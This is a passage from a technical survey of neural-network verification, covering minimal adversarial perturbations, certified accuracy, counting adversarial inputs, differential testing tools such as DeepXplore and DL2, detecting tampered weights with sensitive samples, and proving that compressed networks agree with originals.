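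Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) extended this form to many classes in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. Their program adds a variable for the highest score among the wrong classes, with one switch per class to select which score the variable equals. The program leaves out any class whose upper limit lies below another's lower limit, because that class can never have the highest score.

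A fixed radius also has an advantage, because the solver can compute its limits l and u for a small ball. When Tjeng and colleagues computed them for the whole input space instead, the average time for a fixed-radius query rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds.

### Other ways to measure the change

At (0.8, 0.4) the minimum perturbation is 0.1 in L∞, L2 and L1, because the smallest change that reaches class B alters only x2. At (0.4, 0.3) the minimum depends on the norm. N scores A at 0.1 and B at 0 at this point. B wins outright exactly where x2 > 0.5 and x1 + x2 > 1, so x2 must rise by more than 0.2 and x1 + x2 by more than 0.3.

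| Measure | Quantity to minimise, for a change from x to x' | Addition to the program | Minimum at (0.4, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | ε, with ε ≥ x'_j − x_j and ε ≥ x_j − x'_j for every j | One variable | 0.2 |
| L1 | δ_1 + δ_2 + …, with δ_j ≥ x'_j − x_j and δ_j ≥ x_j − x'_j | One variable per input | 0.3 |
| L2 | (x'_1 − x_1)² + (x'_2 − x_2)² + … | A quadratic objective | √0.05, about 0.22 |
| Number of changed inputs | b_1 + b_2 + …, with −b_j ≤ x'_j − x_j ≤ b_j and each b_j equal to 0 or 1 | One switch per input | 1 |

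The first three forms come from Tjeng and colleagues. The last assumes that inputs lie between 0 and 1, so b_j = 1 leaves input j free and b_j = 0 fixes it.

Solvers differ in which of these distance measures they accept. Nearly every verifier accepts an L∞ ball. Any solver built on linear programming can handle L1, because it needs only linear constraints that link the inputs. L2 needs a solver for mixed-integer quadratic programs, and the number of changed inputs needs one that handles integer variables.

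Bound propagation works for all three norms if the radius ε is fixed. It ends with a linear expression in the inputs, whose minimum over a ball of radius ε is its value at the centre minus ε times a number computed from the coefficients. That number is the sum of their absolute values for L∞, the square root of the sum of their squares for L2, and the largest absolute value for L1. N's margin near (0.8, 0.4) is 1 − 2·x2. Its only non-zero coefficient is −2, so the minimum is 2ε below the value at the centre for all three norms.

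The competition's original query language could not express linear constraints among the inputs, so it could not describe L1 balls. But Ladner and colleagues report that its 2026 successor also handles nonlinear operations.

### How close attacks come to the minimum

Carlini, Katz and colleagues ran the binary search with Reluplex in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017). The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes this as the first serious attempt to calculate the exact minimal perturbation. Carlini's team used a classifier for handwritten digits with three layers of 24 neurons and an accuracy of 97%. They also hardened a copy by adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples that an attack produces during training.

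They chose ten images and, for each, searched for the nearest example of each of the nine wrong digits. That makes 90 searches for each network and norm. Each search began from the result of a strong gradient attack by Carlini and Wagner and stopped when the interval was narrower than 0.001. The Reluplex program supported only L∞, so for L1 they wrote absolute values as |d| = ReLU(2d) − d. This adds a ReLU for each of the 784 pixels, and these searches took longer. The averages below cover only the searches that finished:

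| Network and norm | Finished | Distance found by the attack | Proved minimum | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Plain, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Hardened, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Hardened, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The second row means little because only six searches finished. The other rows suggest that a good gradient attack usually ends near the optimum on a network this small. In many individual cases, though, the true minimum was 30% or 40% lower. The attack had followed the gradient away from the nearest adversarial example and ended in a worse local minimum. A small step towards the optimum let the attack find it, but small random steps rarely helped.

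To assess the defence, Carlini and colleagues compared the 35 L∞ searches that finished on both networks. The average minimal distortion rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. No future attack can undo this gain, but it covers only 35 searches on one small network, and in 7 of them the hardened network was easier to fool. The choice of searches may also matter. Across all 90, using the best known distance where Reluplex ran out of time, the averages were 0.061 and 0.203, a factor of 3.3.

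Reluplex finished far more often on the hardened network, and the researchers could not explain why. They tested whether fewer ReLUs switched on or off between the image and its adversarial example, and found no significant difference. The test was inconclusive because a solver has to consider every neuron that could switch somewhere in the ball, including those that have the same state at both points.

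Tjeng and colleagues compared two digit classifiers that had 4,804 ReLUs each but were trained differently. Queries on one had 121 unstable neurons on average and took 3.5 seconds, while queries on the other had 546 and took 136 seconds.

### From single images to certified accuracy

On small digit classifiers, Tjeng and colleagues computed minimal L∞ distortions two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, though the comparison is rough because they took the Reluplex times from another paper. The best lower bound that incomplete verifiers could prove was less than half the true minimum.

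Much of the speed came from the limits l and u. The tool first computes these limits with interval arithmetic, then solves a slower linear program only where a neuron still looks unstable. Using linear programs from the start doubled the average time. Replacing l and u with a single constant M for both sides, as several earlier encodings did, raised the average time from 3.5 seconds to more than an hour.

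This made it practical to check a whole test set at a fixed radius, with one untargeted query per image. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that are correctly classified and have an unsatisfiable verdict. A satisfiable verdict proves that the image is vulnerable. An unknown verdict also counts against certified accuracy, although the image may be robust. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between the certified accuracy and the share of images without a known witness.

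For one digit classifier and a radius of 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues decided all 10,000 test images in about ten hours on eight processor cores. They found witnesses for 438 images, including 189 that the network misclassified without any change, and proved the other 9,562 robust. Before this, a gradient attack had found 411 vulnerable images, and the best earlier proofs left 582 without a guarantee, so the status of 171 images was open. Their other results include:

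| Network | Radius | Wrong without any change | Attack succeeds | Solver has a witness | No proof, earlier methods | No proof, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, convolutional | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% | 4.38% |
| Digits, convolutional, trained for a larger radius | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% | 48.98% |
| Digits, one hidden layer of 500 neurons | 0.1 | 4.18% | 11.51% | 14.36% | 34.77% | 30.81% |
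| CIFAR-10 photographs, 107,496 ReLUs | 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29% | 78.52% | 77.60% |

At radius 0.4, the attack missed about a fifth of the vulnerable images, mostly those whose minimal distortion was just below the radius. Tjeng and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this by training a network so that its adversarial examples lie just inside the radius, which would make the network look robust under attack when it is not.

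In the third row, the solver reached its 20-minute limit on 16% of the images. The researchers then set 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second's to zero. The share of undecided images fell to 3%, and certified accuracy rose from 69% to 82%. But certified accuracy depends on the solver as well as the network, and the solver found witnesses for slightly more images than before (15.03%), so the rise does not show that the pruned network is harder to fool.

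### What exact answers cost in 2026

The same problem affects current networks, including the six image classifiers that Kaulen trained for provable robustness. Ladner and colleagues give the results of α,β-CROWN by network, with 10,000 queries for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per query:

| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
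| | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

In the first pair, the wide network has higher accuracy than the standard network, but its certified accuracy is almost six points lower. Its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28%, if none of its undecided images are robust, to 74.61%, if all of them are. For the standard network, the range is 66.04% to 72.62%. The ranges also overlap in the other two pairs, so these results don't show which network in any pair is more robust. The 2,994 undecided queries alone used about 35 days of computing time.

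The competition used 60 of the queries, ten from each network, chosen to cover a range of difficulty. α,β-CROWN had already failed to solve three of each ten in the 1,000-second runs. It did best in the competition, with 27 proofs and 11 witnesses. The baseline SuperSimple also found 11 witnesses but produced no proofs.

### Counting the witnesses

A minimal-distortion query finds the nearest adversarial example, but doesn't show whether that example is a rare exception or part of a large region. For N at radius 0.15, the adversarial examples fill the strip between x2 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.55, which is a sixth of the square.

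Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, turned this into a query that returns a number. They worked with binarised networks, whose hidden layers use only the weights +1 and −1 and whose inputs and hidden neurons take only two values, so the number of possible inputs is finite. For an image of m black-or-white pixels, their robustness query counts the inputs that differ from the image in at most k pixels and that the network classifies differently.

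Exact counting is harder than a yes-or-no query. Baluta and colleagues proved that it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any logical formula. Their tool, NPAQ, therefore estimates the count in three steps:

1. It translates the network and the property into a logical formula. The translation introduces helper variables, and these must not make one input count several times. NPAQ therefore counts only distinct settings of the original inputs.
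2. It divides the solutions at random into many groups of roughly equal size.
3. It lists all the solutions in one small group with a satisfiability solver and scales the result up.

In the experiments, NPAQ's settings guaranteed an estimate within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with at least 80% probability. Users can tighten this factor, but lowering it to 1.1 took up to about 25 times as long on the tested queries and hardly changed the estimates. NPAQ solved 97.1% of 1,056 formulas within 24 hours each, for networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters.

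For digit images reduced to 10 × 10 pixels, the least accurate of four networks had an average of 561 adversarial inputs within two pixel changes of an image, or 11% of all inputs that close. Of the inputs with exactly five changed pixels, 22% were adversarial. For the most accurate network, that share was 39%, but NPAQ timed out on 17 of its 30 images, and the two shares differ by less than NPAQ's guaranteed error factor of 1.8. The result is therefore weak evidence that the more accurate network is more fragile.

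Counting was also not essential here. Only 5,051 inputs differ from an image in at most two pixels, few enough to test one by one, and random sampling can estimate shares as large as 22% or 39%. The method is most useful when the input space is huge and violations are so rare that sampling would miss them.

Baluta and colleagues also counted adversarial inputs after adversarial training. In 11 of 16 cases, the adversarially trained network had more of them than the plain one. This does not contradict the gain that Carlini and colleagues had proved. The binarised networks were trained against a weak attack that takes a single gradient step, which is known to leave networks open to stronger attacks. A defence can also push the nearest adversarial example further away and still leave more of them within a given radius.

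A count gives every possible input the same weight, and most possible inputs look like noise. In another experiment, Baluta and colleagues studied trojaned networks, which an attacker has trained to output a chosen class whenever a trigger pattern appears in the image. One such network responded to the trigger on 78% of test images but on only 0.19% of all possible inputs containing it. The test-image figure matters more for an attacker who uses real photographs.

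Later work estimates proportions for networks with continuous inputs. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) calculates probabilities by splitting the input region, as ordinary verifiers do. If a solver cuts N's square of radius 0.15 at x2 = 0.5, it can prove that A wins throughout the lower part and B throughout the upper part, apart from ties on the cut. The areas of the two parts then give the exact proportion, one sixth. In larger networks some parts remain undecided, and their total area is the gap between the lower and upper limits. NNV, a verifier in the 2026 competition, can instead use a statistical method called conformal prediction. According to its developers' description in Ladner and colleagues, this works better on large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

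The same kind of query can count the inputs on which two networks differ, and Baluta and colleagues use this example to introduce their definition. At radius 0.08, N and N' disagree where x2 lies between 0.45 and 0.48, which is 3/16 of the square.

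## Searching for inputs on which two networks disagree, 2017 to 2023

The robustness queries so far compare a network's output with a known label. A second network can replace the label. If two classifiers put the same photograph in different classes, at least one is wrong, and nobody has to label the photograph to find this out. Software engineers call this differential testing, and they had used it on C compilers and PDF viewers before *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) applied it to neural networks.

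### Differential testing of networks

DeepXplore starts from an unlabelled input that all the networks under test assign to one class, c. It picks one network at random and changes the input by gradient ascent to increase

(sum of the other networks' probabilities for c) − λ1·(the chosen network's probability for c) + λ2·(output of one inactive neuron)

The first two terms move the chosen network away from c while keeping the others at c. The third makes the tests more varied by activating neurons that no earlier test has activated. In three trials on handwritten digits, adding this term led to larger changes in the images but 10% to 14% fewer disagreements.

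An ordinary adversarial example must stay close to the original image, because a large change might alter the correct class. DeepXplore does not need to preserve a correct class, so it can make visible changes. Pei and colleagues let it brighten or darken the whole image, cover part of it with a rectangle, or add small black patches that imitate dirt on a lens. One steering network correctly turned left at a bend, but turned right into the guardrail when the image was slightly darker.

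DeepXplore searched for disagreements among three networks for each of five tasks, using 2,000 starting inputs per run. It found between 789 disagreements, for one detector of malicious PDF files, and 2,000, for each of the three detectors of malicious Android apps. It found at least 1,969 for each of the three ImageNet classifiers.

The search gets harder as the networks become more alike. Pei and colleagues compared a small digit classifier with variants of itself and allowed 1,000 steps per search. DeepXplore found no disagreement between two identical copies, which cannot disagree, and none when the training sets differed by a single image, although those networks might disagree on some input. It needed 616 steps on average when the training sets differed by 100 images, and 257 when they differed by 10,000. A user therefore cannot tell from a failed search whether two networks agree on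 every input.

DeepXplore also needs the gradients of every network, which rules out models that a tester can reach only through a web service. Matos Júnior, Cordeiro and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique*, work from outputs alone. Their tool, DAEGEN, sets one random pixel to a random value, runs both networks, and computes a score:

|f1(x') − f2(x')| − c·‖x' − x‖

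The first part of the score measures how far the two outputs differ, and the second measures how far the new image x' has moved from the original x. The constant c sets their relative weight. DAEGEN keeps a change if it raises the score and discards it otherwise. The search stops at the first disagreement or when it reaches its limit on runs.

| Method | Digits: success | Digits: average time | Driving: success | Driving: average time |
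|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, brightness | 73.2% | 5.6 s | 36.6% | 11.0 s |
| DeepXplore, one rectangle | 83.1% | 6.5 s | 92.7% | 8.7 s |
| DeepXplore, small black patches | 62.4% | 7.3 s | 7.0% | 9.3 s |
| DAEGEN | 100% | 0.4 s | 100% | 4.9 s |

These figures from Matos Júnior and colleagues favour DAEGEN partly because it can change any pixel to any value, while each version of DeepXplore is limited to one kind of change. On ImageNet, DAEGEN produced a disagreement in 99.2% of cases, compared with 73.1% for Simba and 76.9% for Tremba, two attacks designed for a single network. Simba and Tremba target only the first network, so they produce no disagreement when the second makes the same mistake.

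### DL2: writing the question separately from the search

DeepXplore and DAEGEN each have one kind of question built in. DL2 lets the user write the question as a list of constraints, which it converts into a function that a gradient search can minimise. A query has up to four parts: "find" declares the unknown inputs, "where" lists the constraints, "init" gives a starting point, and "return" names the value to output. A comma between constraints means "and".

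For the network N and the point x0 = (0.8, 0.4), a search for an adversarial example of class B within an L∞ radius of 0.15 looks like this:

```
find x[2]
where x in [0, 1],
      class(N(x)) = B,
      ‖x − x0‖∞ < 0.15
init x = x0
```

Without the line that contains the norm, the query would accept an input of class B at any distance. A disagreement query needs one more line, because it constrains both networks:

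```
find x[2]
where x in [0, 1],
      class(N(x)) = A,
      class(N'(x)) = B,
      ‖x − x0‖∞ < 0.08
init x = x0
```

Fischer and colleagues give larger examples of the same kind. One describes an image that a network classifies as a truck and that differs from a photograph of a deer by more than 5 but less than 25 brightness levels. Another describes an image that the network classifies as a deer while a particular neuron is off. A third fixes the top nine rows of a digit image to those of a handwritten nine and searches for the remaining rows so that one network classifies the result as an 8 and another as a 9.

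### From logic to a loss

DL2 translates every constraint into a loss, a number that is zero when the constraint holds and positive when it does not. For two quantities t and u and two constraints φ and ψ, the rules are:

| Constraint | Loss |
|---|---|
| t ≤ u | max(t − u, 0) |
| t ≠ u | a positive constant ξ if t = u, otherwise 0 |
| t = u | loss of t ≤ u plus loss of u ≤ t, which is \|t − u\| |
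| t < u | loss of t ≤ u plus loss of t ≠ u |
| φ and ψ | loss of φ plus loss of ψ |
| φ or ψ | loss of φ times loss of ψ |
| not φ | loss of the opposite constraint: "not (t ≤ u)" becomes u < t, and "not (φ and ψ)" becomes "(not φ) or (not ψ)" |

*Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) notes that implication needs no separate rule, because "if φ then ψ" means the same as "(not φ) or ψ".

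Fischer and colleagues prove that the total loss is zero exactly when the whole query holds. They start with the simplest constraints and then consider constraints joined by "and" or "or". The loss for "and" is a sum, which is zero only when both parts are zero, because no loss is negative. The loss for "or" is a product, which is zero when at least one factor is zero.

A loss must also have a useful slope where it is positive. Suppose a query requires two numbers a and b, both between 0 and 1, to equal 1. An older translation, Probabilistic Soft Logic, turns this into max(a + b − 1, 0), which is flat at a = b = 0.2, so a gradient search cannot start there. The DL2 loss is |a − 1| + |b − 1|, which falls as either number rises.

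The disagreement query for N and N' shows how the pieces fit together. N chooses A if h2 < h1, and N' chooses B if h1 is less than its own second score. Near (0.8, 0.4) all the neurons are on, so apart from ties the loss is

max(2·x2 − 1, 0) + max(0.9 − 2·x2, 0)

At the starting point, N already chooses A and contributes nothing. N' also chooses A, by a margin of 0.1, so it contributes 0.1. The slope is −2 in x2 and zero in x1, and a gradient search therefore raises x2. With x1 fixed at 0.8 and ξ = 1, the value Fischer and colleagues used, the loss changes as follows:

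| x2 | Loss from N | Loss from N' | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.43 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 1 (tie) | 1 |
| 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1 (tie) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

The loss shrinks towards zero as x2 approaches 0.45. At exactly 0.45 the two scores of N' are equal, so the strict comparison adds the constant ξ to the loss. Just above 0.45 the loss is zero and the input is a witness. If the query accepted ties, 0.45 would also be a witness. The constant affects only isolated points here and has no slope, so it doesn't guide the search. Fischer and colleagues found that its value made little difference.

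### The optimiser

DL2 minimises the loss with L-BFGS-B, a version of the 2013 attack's algorithm that also accepts lower and upper limits for each variable. L-BFGS-B is slower than plain gradient descent, but a query involves only a few inputs rather than a whole batch of training data. If the search has not succeeded after some time, DL2 restarts it from a random point.

Losses with many terms are hard to minimise, so DL2 takes some constraints out of the loss. For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, requiring every value to lie between 0 and 255 takes 6,144 comparisons, which DL2 passes directly to the optimiser as limits. In the query about the deer and the truck, the loss then contains only nine comparisons between class scores and two conditions on the distance.

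DL2 splits an upper limit on the L∞ distance into a separate limit on each coordinate. If the limit is 0.08 and two coordinates have changed by 0.10 and 0.09, the L∞ distance is the larger change, 0.10, so following its gradient reduces only that change. With separate limits, the search can reduce both changes at once.

DL2 can also use these losses to train a network. It searches for an input that violates a constraint, adjusts the weights to reduce the violation, and repeats. Because the search may miss violations, this training does not prove that the network satisfies the constraint.

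### How often DL2 finds a witness

Fischer and colleagues wrote 18 query templates and filled in each one ten times per dataset, with different classes and images. Seven templates involve two networks. The table shows how many of the ten queries DL2 answered within two minutes and, in brackets, the average time of the successful runs. GTSRB is a dataset of traffic sign photographs.

| Query | MNIST digits | Fashion images | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet |
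|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, chosen wrong class, limited distance | 10 (6.4 s) | 10 (1.8 s) | 10 (6.6 s) | 9 (32 s) | 1 (12 s) |
| Two networks, chosen classes, any image | 10 (0.4 s) | 10 (0.3 s) | 10 (1.0 s) | 10 (0.8 s) | 10 (21 s) |
| Two networks, limited distance from a given image | 10 (7.2 s) | 10 (2.3 s) | 10 (7.0 s) | 8 (40 s) | 0 |
| Two networks, only some pixels may change | 9 (2.2 s) | 10 (0.5 s) | 10 (1.3 s) | 10 (1.2 s) | 10 (18 s) |
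| Two networks, each over 60% sure of its own class | 10 (0.7 s) | 10 (0.4 s) | 10 (1.3 s) | 10 (1.2 s) | 10 (34 s) |
| Two networks, image from a generator network | 10 (3.2 s) | 8 (13 s) | 10 (11 s) | 4 (50 s) | not run |

DL2 answered 308 of 330 queries across all seven two-network templates. On ImageNet, the three templates with a limit on distance succeeded in 2 of 30 attempts, while the other search templates succeeded in 119 of 120. This may be partly because the loss is so large, since DL2 adds a term for each of the roughly 150,000 values in an ImageNet picture.

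Another experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers searched for a change to a picture of a nine that would make the network assign it another class, and required the change to increase steadily along rows and columns of pixels. DL2 solved all nine queries when ten rows and ten columns were constrained. When all 28 rows and 28 columns were constrained, which adds 1,512 constraints, it solved one in the five minutes allowed.

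Without a distance limit, a witness may be an image that looks like noise to a person, even though the two networks confidently assign it different classes. The template with a generator, a network trained to produce realistic images, addresses this by searching over the generator's 100 inputs instead of the pixels. This template was also one of the harder ones.

### What a failed search leaves open

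Fischer and colleagues say they don't know whether the unanswered queries have solutions. Two variations on the example show why this can't be determined from the loss alone.

Suppose the query reverses the classes, so that N must choose B and N' must choose A. No such input exists, because both networks give A the same score and N' never gives B a lower score than N does. Whenever N chooses B, N' does too. Around (0.8, 0.4), the loss falls from 0.2 to 0.1 as x2 rises to 0.45, then stays at 0.1 until x2 reaches 0.5. DL2 would keep searching until it reached its time limit.

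In the next example, a gradient search starts at (0.3, 0.2) on the original query, which has witnesses, with the distance limit removed. The second neuron is off in both networks there, so the loss is the score of A, x1 − x2 = 0.1. The search lowers x1 and raises x2 by equal amounts. Their sum stays at 0.5, so the second neuron of N', which needs a sum above 0.9, stays off. The loss approaches zero as the search nears (0.25, 0.25). At (0.25, 0.25) itself, all the scores are zero, both comparisons are ties, and the loss jumps to 2, with no slope from there on.

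Restarting this second search could make it succeed, but no number of restarts of the first would prove that the two networks never disagree on the region. Such a proof needs a verifier. A small loss is not evidence that a witness is near.

### Inputs that reveal tampering

An exact solver can also search for disagreements, which is useful for security. After uploading a network to a cloud service, its owner can only send inputs and read the outputs. An attacker with access to the service may change some of the weights. To detect this, the owner wants a *sensitive sample*, an input on which the original and altered networks give clearly different outputs.

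Most inputs may be useless for this purpose. N and N', viewed as a network and its altered copy, produce identical scores wherever x1 + x2 is at most 0.9, about 40% of the inputs between 0 and 1. At (0.8, 0.4), their scores for B differ by 0.1, but they assign the same class.

Ideally, one input would expose every alteration an attacker might make. Finding it requires a query of the form "there is an input such that, for all altered networks, the outputs differ", which takes far more computation than an ordinary query because of the "for all". *Sensitive Samples Revisited* (Docena, Wahl and colleagues, 2021) replaced "all altered networks" with one typical case of a Trojan attack, which plants a hidden trigger in the network.

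They assumed that such an attack raises 30% of the weights leading into the output by 0.05 to 0.25 and lowers the others or leaves them alone. The earlier layers stay the same, so both networks have the same values a1, a2, … in the last hidden layer. If the weights change by δ1, δ2, …, the output score changes by

δ1·a1 + δ2·a2 + …

The query requires this sum to be at least 1. The input must also be a modified version of a real image, so that the service provider does not recognise it as a test, and the original network must give it the same class as the real image.

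Docena and colleagues attributed a change to an attack only if the output probability moved by at least one percentage point. This minimum prevents false alarms, because different computers round numbers differently and even an untouched network gives slightly different outputs in the cloud. Converting the weights between 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, a harmless alteration, moved the probabilities for their samples by at most 0.004 points.

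Their solver was Z3, one of the general solvers that had failed on all eight queries in the Reluplex comparison. To make the query easier, they ran the training images through the network and recorded how often each ReLU was on. They then fixed every ReLU in its more common state and ran the solver. If it found no solution, they freed the ReLU whose state had been least predictable and tried again. A solution found with some ReLUs fixed is also valid for the original network, and once every ReLU is free the solver is running the full query, so the method is complete in principle.

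The test networks distinguish speed-limit signs from stop signs in grey images of 14 × 14 pixels:

| Neurons per layer | Z3 alone | Time with fixed ReLUs | Change in probability after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 20, 10, 1 | Solved | 111 s | 12.3 points |
| 40, 20, 20, 1 | Failed | 65 s | 83.4 points |
| 50, 30, 10, 1 | Solved | 264 s | 35.2 points |
| 50, 30, 20, 1 | Failed | 230 s | 2.5 points |
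| 60, 40, 20, 1 | Failed | 36 s | 98.6 points |
| 90, 60, 30, 1 | Failed | Failed | |

All five samples detected the simulated attack on their network. But each sample was tested against only one simulated Trojan, and Docena and colleagues state that an unchanged output does not guarantee that the network is intact. An earlier method that finds sensitive samples by gradient ascent is much faster than a constraint solver, but it needs a suitable starting point and a convex set of allowed inputs, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. A constraint solver can use any set that a formula can describe.

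Disagreements can also help find mislabelled training data. Pei and colleagues trained one digit classifier normally and another on data in which 30% of the nines were labelled 1. They used DeepXplore to generate images that the first network classified as 9 and the second as 1, then searched the training set for the most similar images. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images.

### Choosing networks by how far they disagree

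In 2022, Guy Amir and colleagues used a verifier to compare networks and choose the members of an ensemble, a group of networks that classify an input jointly. An ensemble corrects a member's mistake only if the other members do not share it, so the useful query describes an input that two candidates both misclassify. Suppose A is the correct class throughout the square around (0.8, 0.4). At radius 0.08, N' makes mistakes but N makes none, so the pair has no common error. At radius 0.15, both networks choose B wherever x2 is above 0.5, so combining them does not help there.

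A year later, in *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (2023), the group selected for agreement instead. The problem was to predict which of several trained networks would work on inputs unlike their training data, where no labels are available. The method starts from a distance d between outputs and a region Ψ of inputs. The *pairwise disagreement threshold* of two networks is the largest distance between their outputs anywhere in the region:

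PDT(N1, N2) = the smallest α such that d(N1(x), N2(x)) ≤ α for every x in Ψ

A verifier can calculate the largest distance between the two networks' outputs over Ψ with a series of disagreement queries, each satisfiable if the distance exceeds a given α at some x in Ψ. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024), which presents the same method, uses a binary search like the one for the minimal distortion, starting with the interval from 0 to M, the largest disagreement considered. In this search, however, a satisfiable query raises the lower end of the interval and an unsatisfiable one lowers the upper end.

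For N and N', let d be the difference between their margins and Ψ the square of radius 0.15, with M = 0.4:

| α | Verdict | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Unsatisfiable | 0 to 0.2 |
| 0.1 | Unsatisfiable | 0 to 0.1 |
| 0.05 | Satisfiable | 0.05 to 0.1 |
| 0.075 | Satisfiable | 0.075 to 0.1 |

The exact threshold is 0.1. A gradient search could have found the two witnesses but could not have produced either proof, so it could have raised the lower bound but not reduced the upper bound. The number of queries grows quickly with the number of networks. Ten networks form 45 pairs, and halving the interval ten times for each pair takes 450 queries.

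The *disagreement score* of a network is its average threshold with the others. The procedure computes the scores, removes the networks with relatively high ones, recomputes the averages for the rest and repeats. It can stop when the remaining scores are nearly identical. Here is a made-up example with four networks:

| Network | Threshold with 1 | With 2 | With 3 | With 4 | Score among all four | Score after removing 4 |
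|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.1 | – | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | – | 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | – | 1.00 | – |

Network 4 has the highest score, so it is removed first. The thresholds between the other networks don't change, so the second round needs no new queries. Similar scores alone don't prove that networks agree, because three networks that all differ from each other by 1.0 have identical scores. A user also has to check how large the scores are.

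Amir and colleagues tested the method on networks for three control tasks, including internet congestion control, and reported that the networks remaining after repeated filtering generalised well.

### Is agreement evidence of correctness?

*Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* justifies the method with the "Karenina hypothesis", named after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike. Networks can be wrong in many ways, but correct outputs tend to be similar. If several separately trained networks give similar outputs on unfamiliar inputs, the simplest explanation is that they have all learned the right rule.

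Pei and colleagues labeled the images that DeepXplore had generated by majority vote among networks, then added 100 of them to the training data of three networks that classify digits. This improved accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points more than adding the same number of random or adversarial images, so the votes must have been right often enough to be useful, at least for digits.

Statistical support also comes from an experiment described in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021). Two networks were trained separately and then run on unlabelled test images, and the share of images on which they disagreed was close to the share that each got wrong. Jiang and colleagues later explained this by calibration. If many networks vote on a yes-or-no question and a share p of them vote yes, two networks picked at random disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The votes are calibrated if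 "yes" is the correct answer for a share p of such inputs. A randomly picked network is then wrong with probability p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p, which also equals 2p(1 − p), or 32% when p = 0.8.

Whether the disagreement rate matches the error rate depends on the networks' calibration. If "yes" is correct for only 60% of the inputs on which 80% of the networks vote yes, two networks still disagree on an average of 32% of those inputs, but a single network is wrong on an average of 44%. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that calibration can get worse as disagreement increases, which is when an estimate of the error would be most useful. Checking calibration on new data requires labels, which the method was supposed to avoid.

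Separately trained networks are also not independent in the way the argument requires. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that DeepXplore cannot detect a mistake that all its networks share, but they consider such mistakes unlikely because developers build and train most networks independently. The early adversarial images often fooled several different networks at once, which gives reason to doubt this. Networks that learn from the same examples can pick up the same misleading pattern. If networks 1, 2 and 3 in the table have done so and network 4 has not, the procedure removes network 4, the only one that is right.

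Using a verifier does not solve this problem, because a proved threshold describes only the distance between the networks' outputs on the worst input in the region. Two networks that agree on every realistic input can have a high threshold because of one strange input that the description of Ψ happens to include. Some tasks also have several correct answers. A car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, so two good steering networks may disagree strongly, and a network that steers halfway between them hits the obstacle.

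## Proving that two networks agree, 2018 to 2025

DeepXplore, DL2 and their successors search for an input on which two networks disagree. An engineer who has compressed a network wants a proof that no such input exists. Compression may mean pruning, quantisation (storing a network's numbers with fewer bits) or training a small network to imitate a large one. The engineer has usually spent a long time testing the original, and a proof of agreement would let the test results carry over to the compressed network.

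Two networks with equal test accuracy can still disagree. Teuber and colleagues removed 21% of the weights of a small digit classifier and retrained the rest, and its accuracy was 96.54% both before and after. Each version misclassifies 3.46% of the test images, but not necessarily the same ones, so the two could disagree on almost 7% of the images.

### Three definitions of agreement

Two networks f1 and f2 are *δ-equivalent* on an input region X if none of their scores ever differ by more than δ:

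|f1_j(x) − f2_j(x)| ≤ δ for every x in X and every class j

Top-1 equivalence, which a disagreement query checks, requires only that f1 and f2 predict the same class for every input in X. *Top-k equivalence* is looser, requiring the class that f1 ranks highest to be among the k classes that f2 ranks highest. If f1 scores three classes 5, 4 and 1 while f2 scores them 4, 5 and 1, the pair passes for k = 2 but fails for k = 1.

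N and N' show that δ-equivalence does not imply top-1 equivalence. Their scores for A are identical and their scores for B never differ by more than 0.1, so the networks are 0.1-equivalent on every region. But where all neurons are on, their top classes differ for x2 between 0.45 and 0.5. A smaller δ narrows this strip without removing it. For example, if the two biases differed by 0.01, the strip would be 0.005 wide.

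Two networks can also choose the same class on every input without giving similar scores. A network that multiplies both of N's scores by 10 always chooses the same class as N, but at (0.8, 0.4) it gives A a score of 4, while N gives A a score of 0.4.

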